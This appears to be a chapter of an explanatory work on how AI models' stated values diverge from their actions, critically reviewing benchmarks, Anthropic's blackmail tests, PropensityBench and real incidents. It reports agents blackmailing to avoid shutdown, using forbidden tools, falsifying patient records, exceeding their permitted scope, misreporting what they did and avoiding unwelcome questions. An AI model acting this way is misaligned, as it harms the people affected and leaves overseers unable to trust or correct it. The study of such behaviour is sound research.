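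Publishing that figure would correct the inspectors' beliefs about what their colleagues approve of, but they would still see colleagues accepting gifts. Under Bicchieri's account, inspectors who treat the rule as a social norm also need to expect their colleagues to change their conduct, so they would have to agree to stop together. A reminder of the rule just before each inspection would be a better way for the manager to help than a memo complaining about how many inspectors take gifts.

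## Language models whose choices depart from the values they state

Vera states her principle in one office and faces the gifts in another, but she can remember in the second what she said in the first. A language model usually cannot do this, because it starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones unless its developer adds a way of storing notes. If researchers ask about its values in one conversation and test its choices in another, it makes those choices without seeing its earlier answers.

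### What counts as a value and an action

In these studies, a stated value is a model's answer to a direct question about how much something, such as loyalty, matters. An action is any output the researchers treat as conduct, such as an option picked in a dilemma, advice to a user or a finished task. Researchers write that a model "prefers" whatever it reliably chooses, without implying that it has feelings.

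Developers train a model to predict text, then adjust it to produce more of the replies that human raters approve of. Raters will probably approve of an answer in favour of honesty, so a model can learn to give that answer regardless of how it acts elsewhere. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which models answering surveys, much like people, tended to give answers that make a good impression, which is called social desirability bias. The same training shapes how a model acts. When a model's statements and actions agree, the training may therefore have caused both, as Rosa's routine could explain both her intention and her donation.

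Some human causes of the gap can apply to a model tested in two separate conversations, and others can't.

| Cause of the gap in people | Could it apply to a model? |
|---|---|
| Forgetting the intention | No, because the second conversation never contained the statement. |
| Changing one's mind | Not while the developer leaves the model unchanged, although its answers vary somewhat at random. |
| Missing the opportunity | Not in these tests, because the prompt presents the choice. |
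| Losing money or facing a stern experimenter | There is no clear equivalent, although a model can imitate how people react. |
| Giving respectable answers | Yes, because training rewards approved replies. |
| Answering a question that doesn't match the act | Yes, exactly as in people. |
| Having competing goals | Yes, in the sense that training to be helpful can outweigh a stated value. |

Researchers can also put thousands of questions to one model, each in a new conversation. This lets them compare its statements with its choices across many situations, whereas most surveys of people compare different individuals. Jekauc and colleagues' objection to correlations across a group doesn't apply to comparisons within one model.

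### ValueActionLens

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, present ValueActionLens as the first framework for measuring the gap between the values language models state and the actions they choose. They combined 56 values from a theory by Shalom Schwartz, such as equality and social power, with 12 countries and 11 topics, such as work and health, which gave 7,392 combinations. For each combination, a language model wrote two short first-person descriptions of actions, one expressing the value and one going against it.

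The researchers then gave seven models two tasks. In one, each model rated how much it agreed with the value for that country and topic. In the other, it picked one of the two actions. They used eight wordings of each task and averaged the answers.

In one item, about social power at work in India, a model disagreed with the value but chose an action that begins "I make decisions for my team, delegate tasks effectively". The researchers count this as a mismatch because the action shows control over others, but a manager could sincerely reject power as a value and still set deadlines. In another item, about religion in the United States, a model agreed with loyalty but chose to criticise fellow believers openly instead of supporting them "in every instance", as many loyal people would. The principle of compatibility implies that a broad value should predict such specific acts poorly.

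Shen and colleagues measured the gap in three ways, including alignment distance and alignment ranking. Alignment distance is the absolute difference between the two answers once they are on the same scale. Alignment ranking lists the values in each setting from the largest distance to the smallest. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, "choosing own goals" had the largest distance of any value in the Philippines but only a small one in the United States.

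Their main measure, the alignment rate, is an F1 score:

F1 = 2b / (2b + m)

Here b is the number of combinations in which the model disagreed with the value and chose the action against it, and m is the number of mismatches. The formula doesn't include combinations in which the model favoured the value both times, although these are by far the most common.

The average score ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, which sounds dismal. Yet only 14% to 19% of the combinations were mismatches. Working back from the published scores and mismatch counts gives these approximate totals for the two models:

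| Stated view of the value | Action chosen | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Expresses it | 5,510 | 5,820 |
| Agrees | Goes against it | 415 | 36 |
| Disagrees | Expresses it | 729 | 1,385 |
| Disagrees | Goes against it | 740 | 155 |

GPT-3.5-turbo chose the action that expressed the value about 97% of the time, regardless of what it had said about the value, so it could rarely score on a measure that counts only cases where the answer and the action both disagree with the value. GPT-4o-mini's answers and actions matched in 85% of cases, but two unrelated sets with the same proportions would match in about 71%, so the 85% also overstates how closely they are related. The correlation, which accounts for chance matches, is about 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.24 for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o-mini's correlation falls between the averages of 0.42 and 0.53 for people's intentions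 and behaviour, although the human studies compared different people rather than different situations.

Some of the mismatches may also come from the materials. People from the relevant cultures checked 90 of the actions and judged that 88% correctly expressed the intended stance. One of the researchers then examined 7,106 mismatches for possible harm and assigned a type of risk, mostly discrimination, to 480 of them (about 7%). ValueActionLens shows a real but moderate gap, but it tested models that developers have since replaced, and some of its items stretch the meaning of a value.

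### Reasoning before replying

Multiple-choice questions are an odd way to measure a model's conduct, since people mostly use models by talking to them. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) therefore tests whether the values a model states carry over into the advice it gives. Its framework, VALDI, uses 4,941 short requests for advice, which GPT-4o produced by rewriting 1,194 existing scenarios.

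For each request, the model first indicated whether advice to this user should encourage each of ten values, such as security and achievement, discourage it or stay neutral. The question about values therefore concerns the same situation as the advice, which makes the match closer than in ValueActionLens. In separate tasks, the model replied to the user either directly or after writing out four steps of reasoning. Two other OpenAI models judged which values each reply expressed and whether it encouraged them.

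The researchers computed an F1 score for each of the three stances and averaged the scores, so 1 would mean perfect agreement. The results below come from about 500 of the requests.

| Model | Direct reply | Reply after written reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

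Written reasoning lowered agreement in three of the four models and raised it slightly in Gemini 3 Flash. Rakshit and colleagues use the term *pseudo-deliberation* for reasoning that invokes a value the reply then doesn't follow. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning but didn't express them in its reply, while security and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) carried over more often. The researchers suggest that training for socially acceptable replies filters out the more self-centred values, but they didn't test this.

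The scores exaggerate the gap in two ways. First, the scoring treats a value as neutral if a reply doesn't mention it, so a model whose stated aim was to encourage achievement loses marks for leaving it out, even though good advice rarely covers all ten values. Second, the judge makes mistakes, which would lower the score of even a perfectly consistent model. The judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither problem obviously explains why reasoning lowered the scores, but the drop is only about 0.04 and the reasoning followed a fixed four-step prompt. A model that its developer has trained to reason at length might behave differently.

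Rakshit and colleagues also tried to repair the mismatch in GPT-4o. One method extracted the values from the finished reply, compared them with the stated values, planned corrections and rewrote the reply. This raised agreement from 0.451 to 0.539 after one rewrite and 0.577 after two. Applying the same method to the reasoning alone barely helped, raising agreement from 0.432 to 0.444 after two rounds.

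The same judge guided the rewriting and scored the results, so some of the improvement may come from tailoring replies to that judge. The researchers therefore asked people to compare the replies without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, people thought the rewritten reply matched the stated values better in 68% of comparisons after one rewrite and 65% after two. For repaired reasoning, the figures were 57% and 60%. Each figure comes from at most 60 comparisons and could be off by about 12 points, so rewriting the final reply appears to help, but it is unclear whether repairing the reasoning does. Checking a reply can bring it into line with the stated values, but those values still predict unchecked replies no better than before.

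### Letting the model decline to choose

Most tests of this kind force a model to pick one of two options. A model with no settled preference between privacy and creativity, for example, must still pick one, and its answer may depend on the wording. With 16 values there are 120 pairs, and a ranking built from many such answers would contain a lot of noise.

Mahajan and colleagues tested how much this matters in 24 models. They got each model's stated ranking by asking it which value mattered more in every pair of the 16. They got a second ranking from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas where each option favours some values over others. They then correlated the two rankings, with and without the option of answering "depends" or "equal preference".

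| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models |
| May decline | Must choose | Much higher in general |
| May decline | May decline | Near zero or negative for many models |

When the large model Llama 3.1 405B could decline to rank values, the correlation between its stated values and its choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Even the model that declined least often did so in 48% of those comparisons. The remaining answers presumably reflect stronger leanings, and they predict choices better, much as people are more likely to act on intentions they feel certain of.

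Agreement falls in the last row, where models could decline to choose in the dilemmas. Some declined almost every time, which left only a few choices from which to rank 16 values. A correlation near zero then shows mainly that the ranking is unreliable, not that the model acts against its values. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that measured agreement depends heavily on the method and that researchers should report indecision instead of discarding it. The appropriate method depends on how the model will be used. An assistant can sensibly answer "depends" if it can ask its user for more information, but a system that approves or rejects requests has to choose.

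The researchers also put each model's own ranking of values in its standing instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This improved agreement between stated values and choices in a few models but reduced it in many, including all the Claude models. One possible reason is that a model given 16 ranked values still has to work out which of them a dilemma involves.

### Text about an act and the act itself

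In most of these tests, the "action" is just more text, and it leaves nobody better or worse off. An early example, Gu, Wang and Han's *Alignment Revisited* (2025), compared the general principles models stated with their choices in detailed scenarios. The researchers had to exclude Claude because it stayed neutral when asked about its principles. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that a model is still answering a hypothetical question when it is told that it controls a runaway trolley, so its choice doesn't count as a revealed preference.

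The same objection applies to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026). Eight models from mid-2024 rated, from 1 to 100, how far they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. They rated the human 5 to 31 points higher on average. The models then saw ten past predictions from each and were asked to bet $100 on one of the two. The human and the algorithm were each the better predictor in half of the trials, yet the models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks tested, and in about 70% of trials when the task was to predict students' performance.

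The models had no $100 to lose, so the bet was as hypothetical as the rating. The two questions also differed because only the bet came with a record of past predictions. A person might trust doctors in general and still bet on an algorithm after seeing its results. That difference would not explain why the models often bet on the algorithm when its results were worse. The finding is a good reason not to use a model's general opinions to predict whose advice it will follow.

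Hypothetical choices can still be informative. In the shock experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues, people's answers to a detailed hypothetical version came close to what others did with real money. A language model's text can also be conduct, as when it advises someone on whether to leave a job, which can affect that person's life. VALDI's replies are therefore closer to real conduct than a choice between two descriptions, although no real user received them.

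### Preferences that predicted advice but not effort

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a much closer match between models' statements and their behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) showed five leading models pairs of possible donation recipients, drawn from a list of 72, and asked which they preferred. They measured behaviour in separate conversations because an earlier answer in the same conversation can prime a later one. The study measured preferences between recipients rather than moral values, but it still tests whether a model's statements can predict any of its behaviour.

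A model's stated preferences closely predicted its advice. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the resulting ranking correlated with the model's stated preferences at between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91. This is strong evidence that the preferences are stable. But asking a model which recipient it prefers is nearly the same as asking it which one to give to, and the user acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own preferences.

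Refusals are a more demanding test because the models weren't expressing a preference when they refused. The researchers repeated each request until the model answered, up to 100 times. All five models tended to need more attempts for recipients they ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

The models' stated preferences barely predicted how well they worked. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn a user prize money to donate to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relation. The largest difference was under one percentage point. The researchers found no effect on harder tasks that involved web searches or computer security, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

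This gap is good for users, who get about the same quality of help whichever recipient benefits. Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may outweigh the preferences, or that the preferences are shallow associations that have little effect on behaviour. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) supports the main result. The researchers fitted rankings to seven models' choices between outcomes, and these rankings predicted further choices of the same kind with 94% accuracy. But according to Wang and colleagues, offering preferred outcomes as an incentive did not reliably improve the models' work.

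The reasons that models gave for refusing are more troubling. In the reading task, one model declined more often when a less-preferred recipient would benefit, and in those cases it was also more likely to object that helping would be cheating. But who receives the prize has no bearing on whether helping is cheating. The researchers didn't test this pattern formally, but it resembles the justifications people invent when they don't want to do what they should. It also means that the principle a model cites when refusing may not be why it refuses.

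### Twenty models that had to do what they chose

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten companies and required each model to carry out the task it picked, so its choice had consequences. In one experiment, a model chose between a short version of a job and one twice as long, such as converting 5 or 10 temperatures. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, and in a third, which of two professional assignments to start.

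Models were more likely to pick the short version when the job was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, even when both jobs required equally long answers. This difference was larger in more capable models. More capable models also had fewer circular preferences (choosing A over B, B over C and C over A) among questions. For professional assignments, that trend was much weaker once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured one position, first or second, regardless of which option was there.

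The most relevant result for stated values is that all 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. At the average effect size, a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the more comfortable one about 86% of the time. The researchers call this *covert sycophancy*, because the model avoids giving the unwelcome answer without flattering anyone. A model could do this without ever stating a falsehood, so asking whether it values honesty might not reveal the avoidance. Asking whether it would take on a question with an unwelcome answer would match the behaviour more closely.

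Wang and colleagues show that the models' choices are regular enough to predict, but they did not first ask the models what they valued, so their study can't show whether stated values would have predicted those choices. They argue that having to do the work is a real consequence for the models, but nobody knows whether sorting 80 words is a burden to a model comparable to a dull half-hour for one of Batson's students.

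### Inferring preferences from choices

If a model's choices are regular, a researcher can skip its statements and work out its priorities from what it does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared the two approaches using medical diagnosis. Four models read a patient's details, estimated the probability p that the patient had a condition, and separately chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. A decision-maker who wants to keep the expected cost low would compare three quantities:

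- cost of diagnosing = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- cost of ruling out = p × cost of a missed illness
- cost of deferring = a fixed amount

Suppose the probability of illness, p, is 0.2, and a false alarm and a deferral each carry a loss of 1. If a model reports that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, diagnosing has an expected loss of 0.8 and ruling out the illness has an expected loss of 2, so the model should diagnose. If its choices imply that a missed illness is only three times as bad, the expected loss of ruling it out falls to 0.6, and ruling it out becomes the best option. These numbers are invented, but the models often rated a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied.

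The researchers asked each model to state its costs, both in general and for particular patients, and estimated a second set from its decisions. They then counted how many of those decisions each set would have produced.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
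| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

The inferred costs matched more decisions than the stated costs for every model, though only slightly more for Llama 4 Scout. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's stated costs matched fewer decisions than picking one of the three options at random, which would match about 33%. Asking about a particular patient, as the principle of compatibility recommends, made little difference.

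The comparison is biased towards the inferred costs, because the researchers appear to have estimated and scored them on the same decisions. Fitting only three costs leaves little room for fitting noise, but the result does not yet show that costs which describe past choices better can also predict later ones. Some models also deferred almost every time, so anyone who noticed this could predict their decisions without estimating costs.

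*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) used three social dilemmas, games in which a player's own gain conflicts with the common good. When researchers asked models directly about their preferences, the models' answers suggested more concern for others and the environment than their choices in the games did. Estimates based on a model's choices in one game generally predicted its choices in another at least as well as assuming that it would act almost perfectly on the priorities in its instructions.

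Such forecasts may not hold when the situation changes slightly. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability of illness to the prompt, the models deferred less often and their implied costs changed substantially, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. A hospital that had inferred a model's priorities from cases without a stated probability would have to infer them again before relying on them in cases that included one.

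## AI agents that break rules they can state

Most tests of a language model's values end when the model picks an option or gives advice. An agent can also use tools, so it can do something its instructions forbid. Researchers can then check whether it can identify the act as forbidden, either by asking it separately whether the act was allowed or by showing it a record of what it did.

### A permitted tool that never works

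Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, gave agents a task and two tools that could each complete it, one permitted and one forbidden. In one scenario, an agent needs to read a computer system's logs, and the forbidden tool gets access by forcibly raising the agent's privileges. The instructions name the forbidden tool, warn the agent not to use it and describe the harm that would follow. All the tools are simulated. The 979 scenarios cover computer security, biological and chemical hazards, and agents that copy themselves or dominate others.

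The permitted tool always fails. Each time the agent uses it correctly, it receives an error message indicating that the underlying system, not the agent, is at fault. The agent can try again, say that it is giving up, or use the forbidden tool.

After a first round of up to 12 turns, the researchers send the agent up to 12 messages pressing it to finish, each stronger than the last. Each run uses one kind of pressure, such as a deadline, a financial loss, a threat to replace the agent or an assurance that nobody is checking. The messages start as automated notices and later come from more senior people, up to board members. If the agent gives up, it receives the next message. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or completes all 13 rounds without using it.

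The table shows, for seven of the 12 models, the share of scenarios in which an agent used the forbidden tool at least once. In the last column, the tool had a harmless-sounding name, but its function and the warning in the instructions were the same.

| Model | First round, no pressure | All rounds, with pressure | All rounds, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
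| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Sehwag and colleagues attribute the rise from 18.6% to 46.9% to pressure. But agents under pressure also had 13 rounds in which to break the rule, compared with one round in the first column. If an agent has the same chance, p, of breaking the rule in every round, its chance of doing so at least once in 13 rounds is

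1 − (1 − p)¹³

For GPT-4o, with p at 4.7%, the formula gives 47%, almost exactly the observed figure. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it gives 39%, half the observed 77.8%. These results are the most that repetition could produce at a constant average chance, because a model is more likely to break rules in some scenarios than in others, and extra rounds then add less. Something besides repetition must therefore have affected Gemini 2.0 Flash, and probably GPT-4o. For the other ten models, repetition alone could account for the whole rise.

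More than 90% of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after a message, which suggests that the messages mattered. But any new message might prompt an agent to try something different, particularly after its permitted tool had failed several times. A comparison group that received neutral reminders would show how much of the effect came from the pressure.

### Knowing what is allowed

When asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models said no in more than 99% of scenarios on average. The question was about the same tool in the same situation, so, unlike with Corey's cheating students, a mismatch between general statements and specific acts can't explain the gap between what the models said and did.

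However, the question was about permission, so it measured whether the model could report an injunctive norm, not whether it endorsed the norm or intended to follow it. An employee can correctly say that the company forbids something and do it anyway without breaking her word. *PropensityBench* therefore shows that knowing a rule doesn't ensure obedience, which is a narrower finding than a gap between intention and behaviour.

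Renaming the forbidden tool made o4-mini almost four times as likely to use it, although the instructions still prohibited it by name. The model seems to have relied partly on how dangerous the name sounded, which may explain some of the failures. When someone asks directly whether the tool is allowed, the question draws attention to the rule, much as Cialdini's experiments drew people's attention to the norm against littering, but nothing does this in the middle of a task.

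Some agents explained why they used the tool. The researchers had another model sort these explanations, and the most common was that the task required the tool. Other agents cited the pressure they were under or argued that the benefits outweighed the risks. These explanations suggest that at least some agents knew the tool was prohibited and used it anyway. But a model's stated reason may not be why it made its choice, as with the model that objected to cheating more often when it ranked the beneficiary low.

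### Models that condemn their own conduct

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking about a moral norm in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They gave 12 models 40 workplace tasks in which an honest result would miss a target, and a panel of leading models judged the records. In one task, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients qualified. Without any evidence, MiniMax M2.7 attributed the other 25 patients' ineligibility to "data entry errors" and overwrote their laboratory results so that they would pass.

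Each model that had broken a rule later received the record of its run in a separate conversation and scored it as a judge.

| Model | Runs with a deliberate violation | Violations it later judged unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 46 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 31 of 35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.8% | 23 of 27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 14 of 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2% | 8 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | none to judge |

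Across all the models, the model that committed a violation also condemned it in 247 of 298 cases (83%). A model could score 100% by condemning every record, but the four models on the judging panel agreed with one another on 87% to 95% of runs, so at least those four could tell good conduct from bad.

Li and colleagues call this gap *deliberative misalignment*, without claiming that the model knew it was breaking a rule when it acted. Judging was also easier than acting, because the judge had a scoring guide and a finished record to search for violations, while the agent had a target to meet. Asking the model about the plan before it acted would better test whether it broke a rule it had in mind.

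An experimenter asked the students in Amsterdam to mislead their friends, but nobody told these agents to falsify anything. Each task had two versions, one that demanded the result ("We must ensure...") and one that only described how much depended on it. Agents broke rules in 34% of the tasks that demanded the result and 29% of the others, so a direct demand made only a modest difference.

The setting mattered much more. In two nearly identical tasks, agents had to check whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and write a report. They manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, and in 4.5% when it was for renewing a government research grant. Each figure comes from only about two dozen runs, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. A model's honesty in one setting may therefore be poor evidence of its honesty in another,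 as with Vera the inspector.

Newer models weren't reliably better. Li and colleagues compared nine of the models with their predecessors on the same tasks. The violation rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The changes in the other seven families, five of them improvements, were small enough to be due to chance.

### The blackmail tests

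In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published tests of what it called agentic misalignment. It placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas where they could protect themselves or their goals by harming someone. In the best-known dilemma, an agent reads company emails showing that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

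*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of a model that acknowledged its plan "could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical "gray area", and went ahead because a shutdown would end its ability to serve its assigned goal. This suggests that a model can recognise a moral objection while it is deciding and still override it, and it is better evidence for this than a judgement the model makes afterwards. It is only one example, though, and the softer phrase "gray area" might be an excuse of the kind people make before breaking their own rules.

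Later Claude models did much better, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailing at a rate close to zero and Claude Opus 4.5 scoring zero on Anthropic's full set of these tests. But Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built like the tests. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, so its low blackmail rate did not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere.

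*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers in new tests.

### Staged scenes, recognised tests and honest mistakes

All these scenarios are contrived, and *PropensityBench* is the most contrived because the permitted tool can never work. An employee with a broken tool would usually ask a colleague or wait for a repair. Agents could at least give up instead of using the forbidden tool, and GPT-4o did so in about half of its rounds. Still, the scores measure how agents behave when they are stuck and repeatedly urged to continue.

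Such situations may be rare. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents ran competing coffee roasters in a simulated market. The researchers told the agents only to maximise profit, without setting a target or threatening to replace them, and observed no misconduct. No agent messaged its rival, which price-fixing would have required.

A low rate can still matter if an agent does enough work. Suppose an agent gets badly stuck in one task in 1,000 and breaks a rule in 10.5% of those cases, as o3 did under pressure. It would break a rule in about one task in 9,500, or about 105 times a day at a company that runs a million tasks daily. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and without a measured one, nobody can convert benchmark scores into rates for ordinary use.

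A model might also recognise that it is being tested, and then behave better because it has learned what testers want, or worse because it treats the scene as fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude Sonnet 4 tended to treat it as fiction, continuing the prompt as though it were the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In a related test, where the agent could sabotage research, the model misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 can't have recognised the published blackmail scenario, because Anthropic finished the model's initial training before publishing the scenario. Models trained since then could have read about it, so a blackmail rate of zero in a newer model is harder to interpret. The "evaluation awareness" condition in *PropensityBench* involves telling the agent that oversight is weak, and doesn't measure whether the agent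 suspects a test.

Some apparent violations may be mistakes. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, used the forbidden tool in 57.8% of scenarios before any pressure began. It may have lost track of a warning in its long instructions, even though it could repeat the rule when asked. Li and colleagues tried to separate carelessness from intent by scoring each run from 0 to 5 and counting only scores of 3 or more as deliberate. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, had the second-lowest rate of deliberate violations, but its average score of 1.68 was higher than that of nine other models. Even if all its deliberate violations scored 5, its remaining runs must have averaged about 1, which suggests a lot of careless work.

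Carelessness is a less convincing explanation when an agent rewrites 25 medical records and gives a reason. But the judges were language models, and no person checked their scores. For someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, the difference between carelessness and deliberate rule-breaking affects the remedy more than the risk. Clearer instructions might help a model that loses track of a rule, but not one that considers the rule and overrides it.

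### What happened outside the designed tests

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether AI agents could solve a computer-security challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its usual filters against misuse. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

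According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the institute asked readers to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance", and that neither model is commercially available in the form it tested. Scientific American reports that the institute also saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours".

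The incident shows that agents can cross a boundary with real consequences when nobody has designed the situation to tempt them. It is weaker evidence that they break rules they can state, because an agent told to solve a security challenge might mistake a real organisation for part of the exercise. A count of its actions can't show whether it would have recognised them as forbidden. The figure of 10 in 122 is also not an estimate for ordinary work, since the task was to find ways into computer systems.

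In September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had tested internally whether the model kept to the limits users set, which it calls scope authorisation. The model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early. Jain said it was hard to train a model to overcome obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. *PropensityBench* creates the same conflict by making the permitted tool fail.

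Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model also failed to disclose accurately which actions it had and hadn't taken. Asking such a model whether it stayed within its limits would be a poor check, just as self-reports were for the professors who said they answered every student's email. A user would need an independent record of the agent's actions.

Mint also describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model reached a public chatbot during training, when it was supposed to be working offline. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and other work involving tools for its most capable models.

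### Training on the reasons for a rule

Kutasov and colleagues traced much of the blackmail to a gap in Claude's training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its examples of good conduct were conversations in which the model used no tools. The models had learned what to say about ethics in a chat but had little training in how to act as agents. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that more of the same training didn't fix this. In a scaled-down rerun on a smaller model, the rate of misconduct fell only slightly before levelling off.

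The researchers then tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing, with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
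| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. Every example in both sets showed an agent behaving well, but the examples that also explained why reduced misconduct far more. The amount of training can't explain this difference, because a similar one appeared when the researchers used the same number of examples from each set.

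To get the examples with fuller reasoning, the researchers had told the model that wrote them to oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people. Those examples therefore expressed stronger commitments as well as more reasons than the other set, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

The last row is better evidence that the training taught something general. In these examples a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so it never practises resisting temptation itself. Yet it behaved as well in the tests as a model trained on 28 times as much text about agents in similar scenarios, and did better on a broader assessment of misconduct. Learning reasons seems to help only when the reasons are good. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's written principles for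 it), the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

Another experiment trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behaved well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in an experimental model, although few if any of the stories involved blackmail. Among the models trained on such documents, those that gave better answers to open questions about their values also tended to blackmail less, so what a model said about its values helped predict its behaviour. But some models had trained on many more documents than others, and the extra training could have improved both their answers and their behaviour without either affecting the other.

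These models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked "what do you think", and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can learn a description of good character without applying all of it to itself.

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models with its own tests, and it has used the methods in every Claude model since Opus 4.5. Li and colleagues, who work mainly at universities, provide some independent support. In their workplace tasks, Opus 4.5 broke a rule in 1.3% of runs and Opus 4.7 in none of 80. Because there were only 40 distinct tasks, the true failure rate for Opus 4.7 could still be as high as about 9%. The result also can't show how much of the good conduct came from learning reasons, because Anthropic changed other parts of the training at the same time.
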